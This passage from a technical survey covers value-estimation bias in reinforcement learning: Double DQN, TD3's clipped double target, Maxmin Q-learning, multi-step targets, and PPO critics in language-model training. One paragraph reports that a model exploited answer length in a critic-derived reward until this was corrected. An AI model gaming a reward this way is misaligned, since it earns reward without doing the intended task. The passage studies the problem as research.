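Atari should have been a favorable case for Q-learning. The games were deterministic, so random rewards could not inflate the value estimates, and a network with 1.5 million weights could represent complicated value functions.

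Agents trained with the modified target often collected more reward than DQN, so part of DQN's excess was attainable reward rather than phantom value.

### Errors from any source

The lower bound from the 2015 paper, introduced earlier, shows why overestimation doesn't require noisy rewards. For m actions with the same true value V∗(s), and errors that sum to zero and have an average square of C > 0, the bound is

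maxₐ Q(s, a) ≥ V∗(s) + √(C/(m − 1))

The proof is by contradiction. Since the errors sum to zero, at least one is negative, so at most m − 1 are positive. If every positive error were below √(C/(m − 1)), the negative errors that balance them would be too small for the average square to reach C. With five actions and C = 1, the bound is 0.5, which is reached exactly when four estimates are 0.5 too high and the fifth is 2 too low.

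The lower bound falls as the number of actions rises, although typical overestimates grow, because the bound describes the arrangement of errors that produces the least overestimation. For the double estimator, the corresponding lower bound on the size of the error is zero.

Van Hasselt and colleagues showed in a curve-fitting experiment that overestimation can occur without noise or bootstrapping. They gave ten actions the same true value, which varied smoothly from state to state. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to exact values at a different set of states. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials, which passed through every sample, made larger errors between the samples and overestimated more.

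### Double DQN

DQN already has two networks, the current one with weights θ and the target network with older weights θ⁻. Its target uses only the older weights:

r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a; θ⁻)

Double DQN uses the current network to choose the next action and the target network to value it:

r + γ Q(s′, argmaxₐ Q(s′, a; θ); θ⁻)

Here argmax stands for the action with the highest value. The change adds no weights and very little computation.

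Double DQN only partly separates choosing an action from evaluating it. The two tables in Double Q-learning learn from different experiences, but Double DQN's target network is an earlier version of its current network and shares many of its errors. Just after the current network is copied to the target network, the two are identical, so Double DQN's target is the same as Q-learning's. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore also tested a tuned version that waited three times as long between copies.

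The table gives scores over 49 games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human reference score. In the standard test, games began with up to 30 steps of doing nothing and lasted up to five minutes. In the harder test, games began at points in a human expert's games, so an agent could not rely on a memorized sequence of moves, and lasted up to 30 minutes.

| Test | DQN | Double DQN | Tuned Double DQN |
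|---|---|---|---|
| Standard starts, median | 93.5% | 114.7% | – |
| Standard starts, mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | – |
| Human starts, median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Human starts, mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The untuned agent used settings chosen for DQN, so its gains come from the new target alone. The tuned version also explored less and had a slightly different output layer.

With standard starts, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games and lower in 18, and both scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Replacing DQN with Double DQN raised the score in Asterix from 70% to 180% but lowered it in Centipede from 63% to 21%. DQN already played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns.

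Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated action values in 56 of 57 games, with Montezuma's Revenge again the exception. They then trained two sets of action values, using each to evaluate the actions in the other's targets, as in the 2010 algorithm. Compared with Double DQN, this reduced overestimation in 42 games and raised scores in 47.

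The best agents shared some layers between the two sets of values. Two fully separate networks often underestimated, and they improved on Double DQN by 23% in aggregate, compared with 31% for the main version. Also giving each network its own replay buffer, the setup closest to the original algorithm, lowered the estimates further, but performance dropped substantially in the 11 games tested.

### Soft divergence

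In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, learning was much more stable with Double DQN. The 2015 paper concluded that maximization bias, not the deadly triad, had made DQN unstable. In a larger study in 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues found that both contribute. They trained agents on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of four kinds of target, three numbers of steps before bootstrapping, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling from the replay buffer. They ran each combination three times on each game, for about 20 million frames per run.

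All rewards were between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The study defined soft divergence as any estimate above 100 or below −100. As with the earlier test against the largest possible return, an estimate above 100 must contain phantom value, but a lower one may contain some too, because realistic values were usually much smaller than 100.

The four targets differ in which network chooses the next action and which supplies its value:

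| Target | Chooses the action | Supplies the value | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Current network | Current network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Target network | Current network | 33% |
| Target Q-learning, as in DQN | Target network | Target network | Below 33% |
| Double Q-learning, as in Double DQN | Current network | Target network | About 10% |

The first two targets use the value from the same network, so the drop from 61% to 33% comes from separating the choice of action from its evaluation. Using the value from the target network made learning even more stable, which fits the self-excitation seen in the two-state task.

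Estimates often passed a million early in training and then fell back below 100, much like those in the two-state task with a second learnable number. None became infinite, so unlimited growth looks uncommon in these networks, although each run was only a tenth as long as those in the 2015 study.

Under plain Q-learning, the rate of soft divergence rose from 53% with small networks to 67% with larger ones. With the double target, it stayed at about 10% for every network size. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable, because a network that can store each value separately behaves more like a table.

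Prioritized replay trains more often on transitions with large errors, which makes the data more off-policy. Stronger prioritization raised the rate of soft divergence from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for the double target.

### False values and poor scores

In the 2018 study, settings that produced unrealistic value estimates generally had lower scores. This does not prove that the false values caused the low scores, because the same settings affect learning in other ways. For example, a ten-step target reduces bootstrapping but also spreads the value of a distant reward to earlier states faster.

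Network size was an exception to this pattern. Larger networks produced more unrealistic values under plain Q-learning, but the best-scoring settings used them. Some Q-learning agents also played reasonably well with value estimates of around 1,000, which suggests that they still ranked actions roughly correctly. The best setting used plain Q-learning targets with ten rewards, a large network and uniform sampling.

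The 2015 experiments are better evidence that overestimation does harm, because they changed only the target and scores fell when the estimates began to rise sharply. But changing the target also changes how the agent plays, and therefore what data it collects. The lower scores in 18 games also show that reducing overestimation does not help everywhere.

### Replacing estimates with received reward

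A one-step target contains one received reward and one estimate. An n-step target contains the next n rewards before the first estimate:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ maxₐ Q(sₙ, a)

With plain Q-learning, soft divergence fell from 94% of runs using one-step returns to 21% using ten-step returns. The other three targets also became more stable with more steps.

The earlier task with five worthless actions shows why. With a one-step target and γ = 0.95, fresh errors kept every action's value at 1.27, although no action gave a reward. A ten-step target contains ten real rewards of zero and one noisy maximum, weighted by 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If the stored values are q, the average target is 0.60 × (q + 0.067), so the values settle at 0.10.

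With n-step targets, an average error of c in the maximum produces a lasting false value of cγⁿ/(1 − γⁿ) in this task. At the Atari discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier falls from 99 at one step to 9.5 at ten. Longer targets reduce the false value but don't eliminate it, because they still end in an estimate.

Targets that include more rewards are also noisier. If rewards vary independently and by the same amount, the sum of ten discounted rewards at γ = 0.99 has about three times the standard deviation of a single reward. The learner needs more data or a smaller step size to average out this noise.

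Multi-step targets can also be too low when the recorded actions are worse than those the agent would now choose. In the three-state corridor, moving down from S1 is worth 0.81. Suppose the recorded agent moved down from S1 and then back up from S2. The one-step target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is correct. The two-step target is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0.81 ≈ 0.66, because it includes the wasted move.

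This off-policy error lowers the estimate of the best possible value, because the rewards a real policy collected cannot, on average, exceed what the best policy would have collected. Long multi-step targets therefore reduce phantom value, but they can cause underestimation instead when the data is poor.

### Errors over long tasks

Small errors can add up when a task has thousands of steps. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, studied this in offline learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of records. They collected up to a billion transitions for each of four difficult simulated robot tasks, 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all the tasks. Using networks with up to 591 million weights helped on some tasks, but the methods did not master them.

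To isolate the cause, Park and colleagues trained DQN with one-step and 64-step targets on simple combination locks, which are chains of 256 to 4,096 states with two actions in each state. The correct action moves the agent to the next state, and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal.

The two agents had similar TD errors, so both appeared to fit their targets about equally well. But the one-step agent's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks gave little or no improvement.

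Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derived an exact relation that explains this. Consider a fixed path of H steps without discounting or randomness, and let Qₜ be the estimate at step t. The mismatch between this estimate and its one-step target is

eₜ = Qₜ − rₜ − Qₜ₊₁

The true values satisfy the same equation with a mismatch of zero. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that eₜ is the value error at step t minus the value error at step t + 1. If the value at the end is known, adding up the mismatches gives

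value error at step t = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_(H−1)

Suppose a path has 1,000 steps and every estimate is 0.01 above its target. The first estimate is 10 too high. If the mismatches are instead independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, most of them cancel, and the typical error at the start is only 0.01 × √1000 ≈ 0.32. The mean squared TD error is 0.0001 in both cases, so the training loss is the same. With discounting, the accumulated error levels off over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps.

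The lock experiments measured the size of the errors without separating overestimates from underestimates, so they show how errors accumulate but not how much phantom value results.

Longer targets have fewer mismatches to add up, but they include more of the recorded agent's mistakes. Xu and colleagues approximate the squared error at the start as

(H/n) L + (1 − 1/n)² H² A²

L is the mean squared TD error, and A is the average loss from following a recorded action instead of the agent's current policy. For H = 1,000, L = 0.0001 and A = 0, the typical error is 0.32 at one step and 0.10 at ten. If A is 0.001, the error at ten steps rises to about 0.91, nearly three times the one-step error.

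They tested this trade-off by adding wrong actions to the combination lock's records. With clean records, the one-step error grew about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states, while 64-step targets avoided the increase. But the 64-step estimates were badly wrong even when only 0.2% of the later actions were wrong and 88% of the 64-step sequences contained no mistakes.

One method chooses the length of each target separately. At each recorded action, it draws several alternatives from a model that imitates the recorded behavior. If the critic's estimate for the recorded action is at least as high as its estimate for the best alternative, the target continues through that action to later rewards. Otherwise the target stops and uses a value estimate. Earlier corrections needed the probability of each action under both the behavior policy and the learned policy, and many modern policy models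 do not provide these probabilities.

Most of the resulting targets were short. In robot tasks with a limit of 16 steps, 77% used one step, 17% used two and none used more than six. The method succeeded in 74% of attempts on average, compared with 49% for fixed eight-step targets. On a second benchmark, with episodes of 1,000 to 5,000 steps, a version that scores blocks of 25 actions succeeded in 82% of attempts, compared with 53% for fixed targets of 100 steps and 46% for 200.

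The method still depends on how the critic ranks actions, a limitation Xu and colleagues acknowledge. If an alternative action has an inflated value, the target stops at the recorded action and uses the inflated estimate. Phantom value can therefore keep the target from including the later rewards that would correct the estimate.

Switching one method from one-step to n-step targets, with the same network and training objective, also substantially improved its results on many of Park and colleagues' robot tasks. Their best method also split the policy into a part that sets subgoals and a part that reaches them, but it still did not master all four tasks. Shortening the horizon may help only up to a point. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training only on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even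 with unlimited data.

### Critics in language-model training

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. Each action is the next token, a word or part of a word, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. In math training, the only reward usually comes at the end, for a correct answer. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method, trains a critic to predict this reward from every point in the text. PPO then makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning the result was better than the critic had predicted.

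PPO's λ setting determines how much it relies on the critic's later estimates when it calculates advantages and the critic's targets. At λ = 1, it uses only the rewards that follow. Lower values mean more bootstrapping.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that standard PPO failed on math problems that require long reasoning. The model's answers became much shorter and less accurate. The researchers traced part of the problem to the critic's starting weights, which developers usually copy from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers, so it tends to give unfinished ones low scores.

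The critic's predictions therefore rise as the text gets longer, even if the chance of success stays the same. If the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the true value stays at 0.5, the TD errors add up to a gain of 0.3 that no reward supports. The early estimates are too low, so they contain no phantom value, but the advantages are too high. Yuan and colleagues found that this upward bias was strongest for early tokens and concluded that it pushed the model towards short answers.

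The usual setting of λ = 0.95 caused another problem. It multiplies the final reward's weight in a state's target by 0.95 for every token between that state and the reward, which leaves 0.6% after 100 tokens and practically nothing after 1,000. The targets for early states then consist almost entirely of the critic's own estimates.

Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on complete answers from a fixed policy. They then used λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the advantages, where reducing noise matters more. Standard PPO solved 5.6% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Pretraining the critic but using the same λ for both raised this to 29.4%, and the full method reached 41.9%. *VAPO* (2025) adopted both changes.

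With λ = 1, the critic's targets don't include its own estimates, so bootstrapping cannot sustain false value, but the critic can still be wrong. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, estimated true values by having the model finish the same partial answer many times. The chance of success often changed sharply within an answer, while the critic's predictions stayed fairly flat.

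Li and colleagues attribute this partly to every token in an answer having the same target, the final reward R. For a single answer, the critic's mean squared error equals

(average prediction − R)² + variance of the predictions within the answer

Training the critic on that answer therefore penalizes any difference between its predictions. Neighboring states also share almost all their text, so they produce similar updates. Training the critic at only three well-separated points per answer reduced its squared error by 36% at a point 30% of the way through the answer, and by 11% and 21% at two later points.

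A flat prediction can be wrong even when the targets are identical. *EasyPPO* (2026) shows that noise in the returns makes the updates larger and less stable but leaves the best prediction unchanged. With enough varied answers and a flexible enough critic, the true values would still give the lowest average error. In practice, when an answer already contains a serious mistake, a flat critic can give it a value that is too high for the current model, though a better model might recover from the mistake.

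*TPPO* (2026) reports that these critics also sometimes predict a rise in value where repeated completions show a fall, or the reverse, and that they predict the direction less accurately as training continues. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that larger critics are not reliably more accurate and that results vary considerably with the random seed. It proposes critics that reason in words before they give a value.

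Many developers avoid the problem by removing the critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average instead of a value estimate. However, it gives every token in an answer the same credit.

Wei, Pu and colleagues compared the two methods in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), using more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the batch size, the number of attempts the model learns from in each update. A larger batch averages out random noise but leaves the critic's bias unchanged, so they expected critics to help most with small batches.

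On math problems, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with smaller batches, and the methods tied at 2,048.

Across simulated control and language tasks, GRPO led PPO at the largest batch size in six of seven comparisons when PPO bootstrapped heavily from its critic's later estimates, but in only six of 16 when PPO bootstrapped lightly. In the control tasks, removing bootstrapping entirely gave almost the same results as using the least. All these critics learned from complete returns, so the bias came from using their estimates to calculate advantages.

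A critic's errors become more serious if its estimates replace the reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) freezes a critic from an ordinary PPO run and uses its calibrated score as the only reward for further training. The score depended partly on the length of the answer, which the model could exploit. Correcting for length and reducing the score to pass or fail stopped this. The model then matched ordinary PPO on answers of up to 5,120 tokens, without using any correct answers during the further training.

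## Clipped targets and the underestimation they cause (2018–2026)

Double DQN was designed for games in which the agent picks from a short list of actions. Robots with continuous actions usually learn by actor-critic methods, which also overestimate values even though they don't compute a maximum. Since 2018 the usual correction has been to train two critics and use the smaller of their estimates in the target. This greatly reduces overestimation, but it can also push estimates below what the rewards justify.

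### How an actor reproduces maximization bias

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), published in 2015, adapts DQN to continuous actions. Its actor π outputs one action for each state, and its critic learns from the target

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

DDPG then adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimates of the actor's own actions. This moves the actor towards actions with higher estimates, whether those estimates are accurate or not.

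Suppose the true value of action a in some state is −a², so the best action is 0 and is worth 0. The critic's estimate is −a² + a or −a² − a with equal probability, so it is correct on average for every action. An actor that maximizes this estimate chooses a = 0.5 in the first case and a = −0.5 in the second. Either way, the critic's estimate for the chosen action is 0.25, while its true value is −0.25. The target then includes 0.25 as the value of a state in which no action is worth more than 0.

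Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that a single small step of the actor can be enough to cause overestimation. They compared the actor's step, which follows the critic, with an imaginary step that follows the true values. The critic's estimate is at least as high for the actual step as for the imaginary one, but the true value of the actual step is no higher. So if the critic does not underestimate the result of the imaginary step on average, it cannot underestimate the result of the actual step, and it will usually overestimate it.

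The excess from one step may be tiny, but it can grow if the actor chooses an overestimated action, because later targets then include that action's inflated estimate. To see whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes. The estimates were clearly too high on both robots. Part of this excess may be reward that a better policy could have collected.

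The actor-critic equivalent of Double DQN's target is

r + γQ⁻(s′, π(s′))

where π is the current actor and the minus sign marks the target network. This target overestimated about as much as DDPG's. An actor changes slowly, so the current and target networks stay nearly identical and share most of their errors.

Fujimoto and colleagues also tried the original scheme from 2010, with two actors and two critics. Each actor is trained to maximize its own critic's estimate, and the other critic supplies the value for the target. This worked better but left some overestimation, because both critics learn from the same replay buffer and from each other's estimates. In some states, the second critic gave the first actor's action an even higher value than the first critic did, although the first critic's estimate was probably already too high.

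### The TD3 target

For such states, Fujimoto and colleagues proposed using whichever estimate is smaller. Their algorithm, twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), has the target

y = r + γ min[ Q₁⁻(s′, ã), Q₂⁻(s′, ã) ], with ã = π⁻(s′) + ε

Its terms work as follows:

- The reward r is the whole target if the robot has fallen or otherwise failed. If the episode has merely run out of time, the target keeps its second part.
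- The discount factor γ is 0.99.
- The action π⁻(s′) comes from a slowly updated copy of the actor.
- The noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.2, with a cutoff at ±0.5. It makes the critics learn the value of a small area around the action, so a narrow false peak counts for less.
- The minimum selects the lower of the two target critics' estimates for that action.

TD3 trains both critics on the same target y, but it trains the actor to maximize only the first critic's estimate. It updates the actor and the target networks once for every two critic updates, which leaves time for the critics' errors to shrink before the actor can exploit them.

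An experiment on Hopper supports the delay. Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics with target networks that followed at different speeds, including some with no lag. The value estimates converged at every speed when the actor was fixed, but they diverged when the actor kept learning from the critic and the target networks followed too quickly. In this experiment, bootstrapping led to divergence only when the actor could also learn from the critic's errors.

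The clipped double target can never exceed the target that uses the first critic alone. It may be too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation a lesser problem than overestimation. The actor is trained to favor actions with high estimates, so it tends to pass on overestimates but not underestimates.

With two exact tables, the underestimation disappears. Both tables move towards the same target, so each update multiplies the gap between their two entries by 1 − α. As the gap closes, the minimum stops having any effect, and the method becomes ordinary Q-learning, which converges to Q∗. Neural networks keep making different errors, so the gap between them may not close.

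### What each part of TD3 contributes

Fujimoto and colleagues trained TD3 on seven simulated tasks for a million steps each, with ten runs per task. It matched or beat six alternatives on every task except one pendulum task, where it did negligibly worse. They then removed or replaced one part of TD3 at a time and tested each version on four of the tasks. The table gives average returns at the end of training.

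| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG with TD3's settings | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| The same, plus the minimum | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 without the noise ε | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| TD3 without the delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
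| TD3 with Double DQN's target | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| TD3 with two actors and two critics | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |

Removing the minimum lowers the return by 80% on Ant and by about 44% on Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, removing it raises the return slightly, and adding it to DDPG lowers the return by almost a quarter. It is unclear whether overestimation on HalfCheetah is small or merely harmless, because the published comparisons of estimates with actual returns cover only Hopper and Walker2d.

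Soft actor-critic (SAC), a rival method that also rewards the actor for varying its actions, soon adopted the clipped double target too.

### Two meanings of clipping

Researchers use "clipping" for two different operations. The clipped double target compares two estimates and requires no knowledge of the task. A cap replaces any estimate above a known limit on the return, such as R/(1 − γ), with that limit.

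Taking the minimum of two critics and capping value estimates fail in different ways. If both critics estimate 1,000,000 in a game where no return can exceed 100, the minimum is still 1,000,000. A cap at 100 would reduce that estimate to 100, but it would not correct an estimate of 90 for a state worth 10. If the estimates reach the cap everywhere, the critic becomes flat and the actor has no gradient to follow.

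*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound that indicates how much overestimation a cap could remove. If no reward is larger than R in size, and errors are independent and average zero, an average update of Double Q-learning keeps all values within R/(1 − γ) of zero, provided they start there. For ordinary Q-learning, the guaranteed range widens to (R + Rₑ)/(1 − γ), where Rₑ is the average size of the largest error in a state. If R and Rₑ are both 1 and γ is 0.99, this bound allows values up to 200, but no return can exceed 100, so a cap at 100 would remove the excess.

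Even a correct cap can lower some estimates too far. If a state's true value equals the cap and its estimate has a standard normal error, clipping the estimate at the cap lowers its average by 0.40.

### Negative value without a source

Take again the single looping state without reward, whose true value is 0. Let two critics estimate this value with independent standard normal errors, which average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The smaller of the two is too low by 1/√π on average, or about 0.56. If both critics store the value q, the average target is

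0 + 0.99 × (q − 0.56)

The stored value therefore settles near −0.99 × 0.564/0.01, or about −56. No penalty in the task accounts for it. This is phantom value with the opposite sign, and the same factor of 1/(1 − γ) enlarges it.

An agent choosing between this loop and an exit with a penalty of 10 would take the exit. Entering the loop would not correct the estimate, because every new target contains the same bias.

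Real critics share their training data, so their errors are correlated and the minimum lowers the target by less than it would if the errors were independent. With a correlation of ρ, the shortfall is 0.56 × √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, the shortfall is 0.18 and the value settles near −18.

The downward bias is also smaller when the agent picks its action for a high estimate, because the selection pushes the other way. Suppose n actions are equally good, and both critics have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The agent takes the action that the first critic rates highest and uses the smaller of the two estimates for it. A short calculation gives an average error of

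−2ε / [(n + 1)(n + 2)]

In the earlier task with five worthless actions, where ε was 0.1 and γ was 0.95, ordinary Q-learning settled at 1.27. With the clipped double target, the stored values would settle at about −0.09. The upward bias from taking the maximum and the downward bias from taking the minimum almost cancel when many actions are equally good, but when one action is clearly best, the average error is −ε/3.

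### Three fixed points in a two-state task

An estimate that is too low can also sustain itself. Ren and colleagues showed this with a two-state task. In s₀ the agent can stay, for a reward of 1.1, or move to s₁, for a reward of 1. In s₁ both actions give a reward of 1 and lead back to s₁. At γ = 0.99, s₁ is worth 100, and s₀ is worth 110 to an agent that always stays.

They gave every estimate an independent error between −1 and 1 and applied Double Q-learning. The average update has three fixed points, and the estimated value of s₁ is correct, at 100, in all three.

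| Estimated value of s₀ | Probability of staying |
|---|---|
| 100.162 | 62.2% |
| 101.159 | 92.9% |
| 110.0 | 100% |

At the lowest fixed point, the target for staying is 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.162 = 100.26, and the target for moving is 100. The gap is only 0.26, so errors often reverse the ranking, and the agent picks the worse action 38% of the time. Averaging the two targets at these frequencies gives s₀ a value of 100.162 again, so the gap stays small. At the highest fixed point, the gap is 10, which is too large for errors of at most 1 to reverse the ranking.

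Several fixed points are possible because a higher target for staying both makes staying worth more and makes the agent more likely to stay. Suppose staying leads by 1, so that the agent chooses it 87.5% of the time. Raising its target by 0.01 adds 0.00875 through the first effect and 0.0025 through the second. The total, 0.01125, exceeds the original increase even after discounting by 0.99. Self-excitation can therefore occur in an exact table, with no shared weights.

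The middle fixed point, 101.159, therefore acts as a threshold. Values slightly above it tend to drift up to 110, and values slightly below it drift down to 100.162.

The general proof first shows that at least one fixed point exists. The average update is continuous and maps a bounded range of values into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some point unchanged. The proof then gives a condition for having more than one fixed point. If a small increase in one action's target can raise the average result by more than that increase, Ren and colleagues can construct a single-state task with at least two fixed points. They choose the task's reward and discount factor so that the update leaves the values at both ends of the increase unchanged.

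Ordinary Q-learning never meets this condition, because a maximum cannot rise faster than its inputs. Ren and colleagues left open whether it could have several fixed points for some other reason, but in their model it cannot. If two sets of values differ by at most x, their targets differ by at most γx, and adding the same noise to both and taking the maximum cannot widen the difference. The update would therefore bring two distinct fixed points closer together, which is impossible because it leaves fixed points unchanged. Ordinary Q-learning thus has one fixed point, which is usually too high, while Double Q-learning can have several, none of them too high.

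Every fixed point of Double Q-learning in this model equals the true value of some policy. The errors of the second set of estimates average zero for whichever action the first set selects, so the average update follows the Bellman equation for an agent that chooses actions with the same noise. An agent that stayed in s₀ with probability 62.2% would have an expected return of 100.162, equal to the estimate. Real rewards therefore account for the whole estimate, although it is far below the best possible value.

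Ren and colleagues also describe bias as "imaginary rewards". Any fixed point is the optimal value of an altered task, in which each state's reward includes the average error the method adds there. The imaginary reward is 0.067 per step for ordinary Q-learning in the task with five worthless actions, and −0.56 for the clipped double target in the loop with one action.

In a slightly different version of the two-state task, clipped double Q-learning has three fixed points, with estimates of 100.491, 101.833 and 101.919 for s₀. In the original version, where the true values are 110 for s₀ and 100 for s₁, the clipped target would reverse the order of the two states. An agent that always stays in s₀ has one clearly best action, so its imaginary reward is −1/3 per step and s₀ gets a value of (1.1 − 1/3)/0.01 ≈ 77. The two actions in s₁ are equally good, so the imaginary reward there is only −1/6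 per step and s₁ gets a value of about 83.

### Raising the floor

Random errors can push the estimates out of a poor fixed point, but this takes a long time. Ren and colleagues ran Double Q-learning on the two-state task 1,000 times, with normally distributed errors and starting values of 100. After 200,000 rounds of updates, nearly a third of the runs had still not found the best solution.

Their remedy puts a lower bound under the target:

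y = max( ordinary double target, planned value )

The planned value comes from a simplified model of the task. The agent merges states that look the same at low resolution, estimates their rewards and transitions from its stored experience, and solves this smaller task exactly in a table. To keep the planned value from being too high, the agent ignores actions it has never tried.

In the two-state task, a floor of 100.5 under the value of s₀ was enough to free the agent, although the true value is 110. A floor of 100 also seemed to work. A floor raises the average estimate slightly because it cuts off low errors and keeps high ones, whereas a cap lowers the average.

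On Atari games, adding the floor improved both Double DQN and a clipped version of it. Without the floor, the clipped version hardly outperformed Double DQN, but it did better in most games when both had the floor. One likely reason is that the more cautious target limits the spread of errors from the planned values. The plan alone could not match deep Q-learning.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the floor can also create phantom value. If merging states makes a planned value too high, the maximum copies that error into the target.

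### Choosing how much to correct

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-Learning*, turned the strength of the correction into a setting. The agent keeps k sets of estimates, takes the lowest one for each action, and then picks the action for which this lowest estimate is highest:

r + γ maxₐ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a)

With k = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning. For n equally good actions and errors between −ε and ε, the average error in the target is

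γε(1 − 2t), where t = [1/(1 + 1/k)] × [2/(2 + 1/k)] × … × [n/(n + 1/k)]

At k = 1 the formula reduces to the one that Thrun and Schwartz derived in 1993. As k grows, the bias falls towards −γε. Applied to the task with five worthless actions, it gives the following results:

| Sets of estimates | Value at which the estimates settle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | about 0 |
| 4 | −0.34 |
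| 8 | −0.99 |

Three sets are almost exactly right here, but a state with only two equally good actions needs two sets. Since k is the same everywhere, some states will be overestimated and others underestimated. The table also assumes that the errors stay the same size as k increases, but if the sets divide a fixed amount of data, each set's errors grow with √k.

Lan and colleagues proved that the method converges to the true values when each value is stored exactly in a table. Their proof covers any target that meets two conditions. The target must equal the ordinary maximum when all sets of estimates agree, and must never change by more than the largest change in any estimate. Under the second condition, Ren and colleagues' model cannot have more than one fixed point, by the same argument as for ordinary Q-learning. Clipped double Q-learning violates this condition because a tiny change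 in one critic can switch the chosen action and make the target jump.

### When overestimation helps

Lan and colleagues tested both overestimation and underestimation in a variant of Sutton and Barto's two-state task, where going right gives no reward and going left leads to a choice of eight actions with random rewards. The average of these rewards is slightly positive in one version of the task and slightly negative in the other.

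When the average was negative, every method learned to go right, and Double Q-learning was the fastest. When it was positive, ordinary Q-learning learned to go left fastest, while Double Q-learning underestimated the second state so much that it settled on the wrong policy. Maxmin with two to eight sets of estimates moved towards the correct policy, though more slowly than Q-learning.

Overestimation leads an agent to visit noisy parts of a task, while underestimation leads it to avoid them. Which bias is better depends on whether those parts are worth visiting, and the agent does not know that in advance.

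Maxmin with neural networks matched or outperformed the methods it was compared with on seven small games. On two of them, Pixelcopter and Asterix, agents with few sets of estimates learned faster at first but ended with lower scores than agents with many.

Other methods adjust the correction in finer steps. Randomized ensembled double Q-learning (2021) keeps a larger group of critics and takes the minimum over a small random subset for each target. Truncated quantile critics (2020) predict a distribution of returns instead of one average, and drop the highest part of it when they form a target. *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) uses a version of this that draws samples from two critics, discards a fixed percentage at the top and trains on the rest.

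Discarding high returns also removes real rewards. Suppose a return is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the critic has learned this distribution perfectly. Dropping the highest quarter of the samples leaves two samples of −1 for every +1, so the target is −1/3 instead of 0.

### Is the minimum still needed?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that agents don't need to take the minimum of two critics if something else limits their value estimates. On most of the tasks tested, removing every correction still lowers performance.

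Omura and colleagues kept the minimum in their 2025 study but added an adjustable upward bias. They weighted the critic's squared error by τ when the target is above the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is below. At τ = 0.5, this is ordinary training. At τ = 0.9, errors from targets above the estimate count nine times as much as errors from targets below it, so the estimate moves closer to the highest targets.

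On ten simulated movement tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, ordinary SAC averaged 658. Fixing τ at 0.7 raised the average to 731, but 0.9 lowered it to 588 and 0.95 to 365. Starting at 0.9 and gradually reducing τ to 0.5 gave the best result, 746. A modest upward push therefore improved SAC with its minimum, perhaps because the minimum overcorrects, or because a target closer to the maximum speeds up learning. Every version kept the minimum, so the results don't show what happens without it.

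Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, replaced the second critic with a penalty. A single critic predicts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its one-step target, and both the target and the actor use μ − βσ. The programmer sets β, which determines how pessimistic the agent is. To stop the critic from overfitting, Özalp used layer normalization and dropout, which randomly switches off a few of the network's units during training. Özalp cites a 2024 study by Nauman and colleagues, which found that regularizing the networks this way also reduces overestimation.

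Özalp tested five levels of pessimism on nine tasks, with five runs each. The table shows the final scores for five of them.

| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.125 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.375 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
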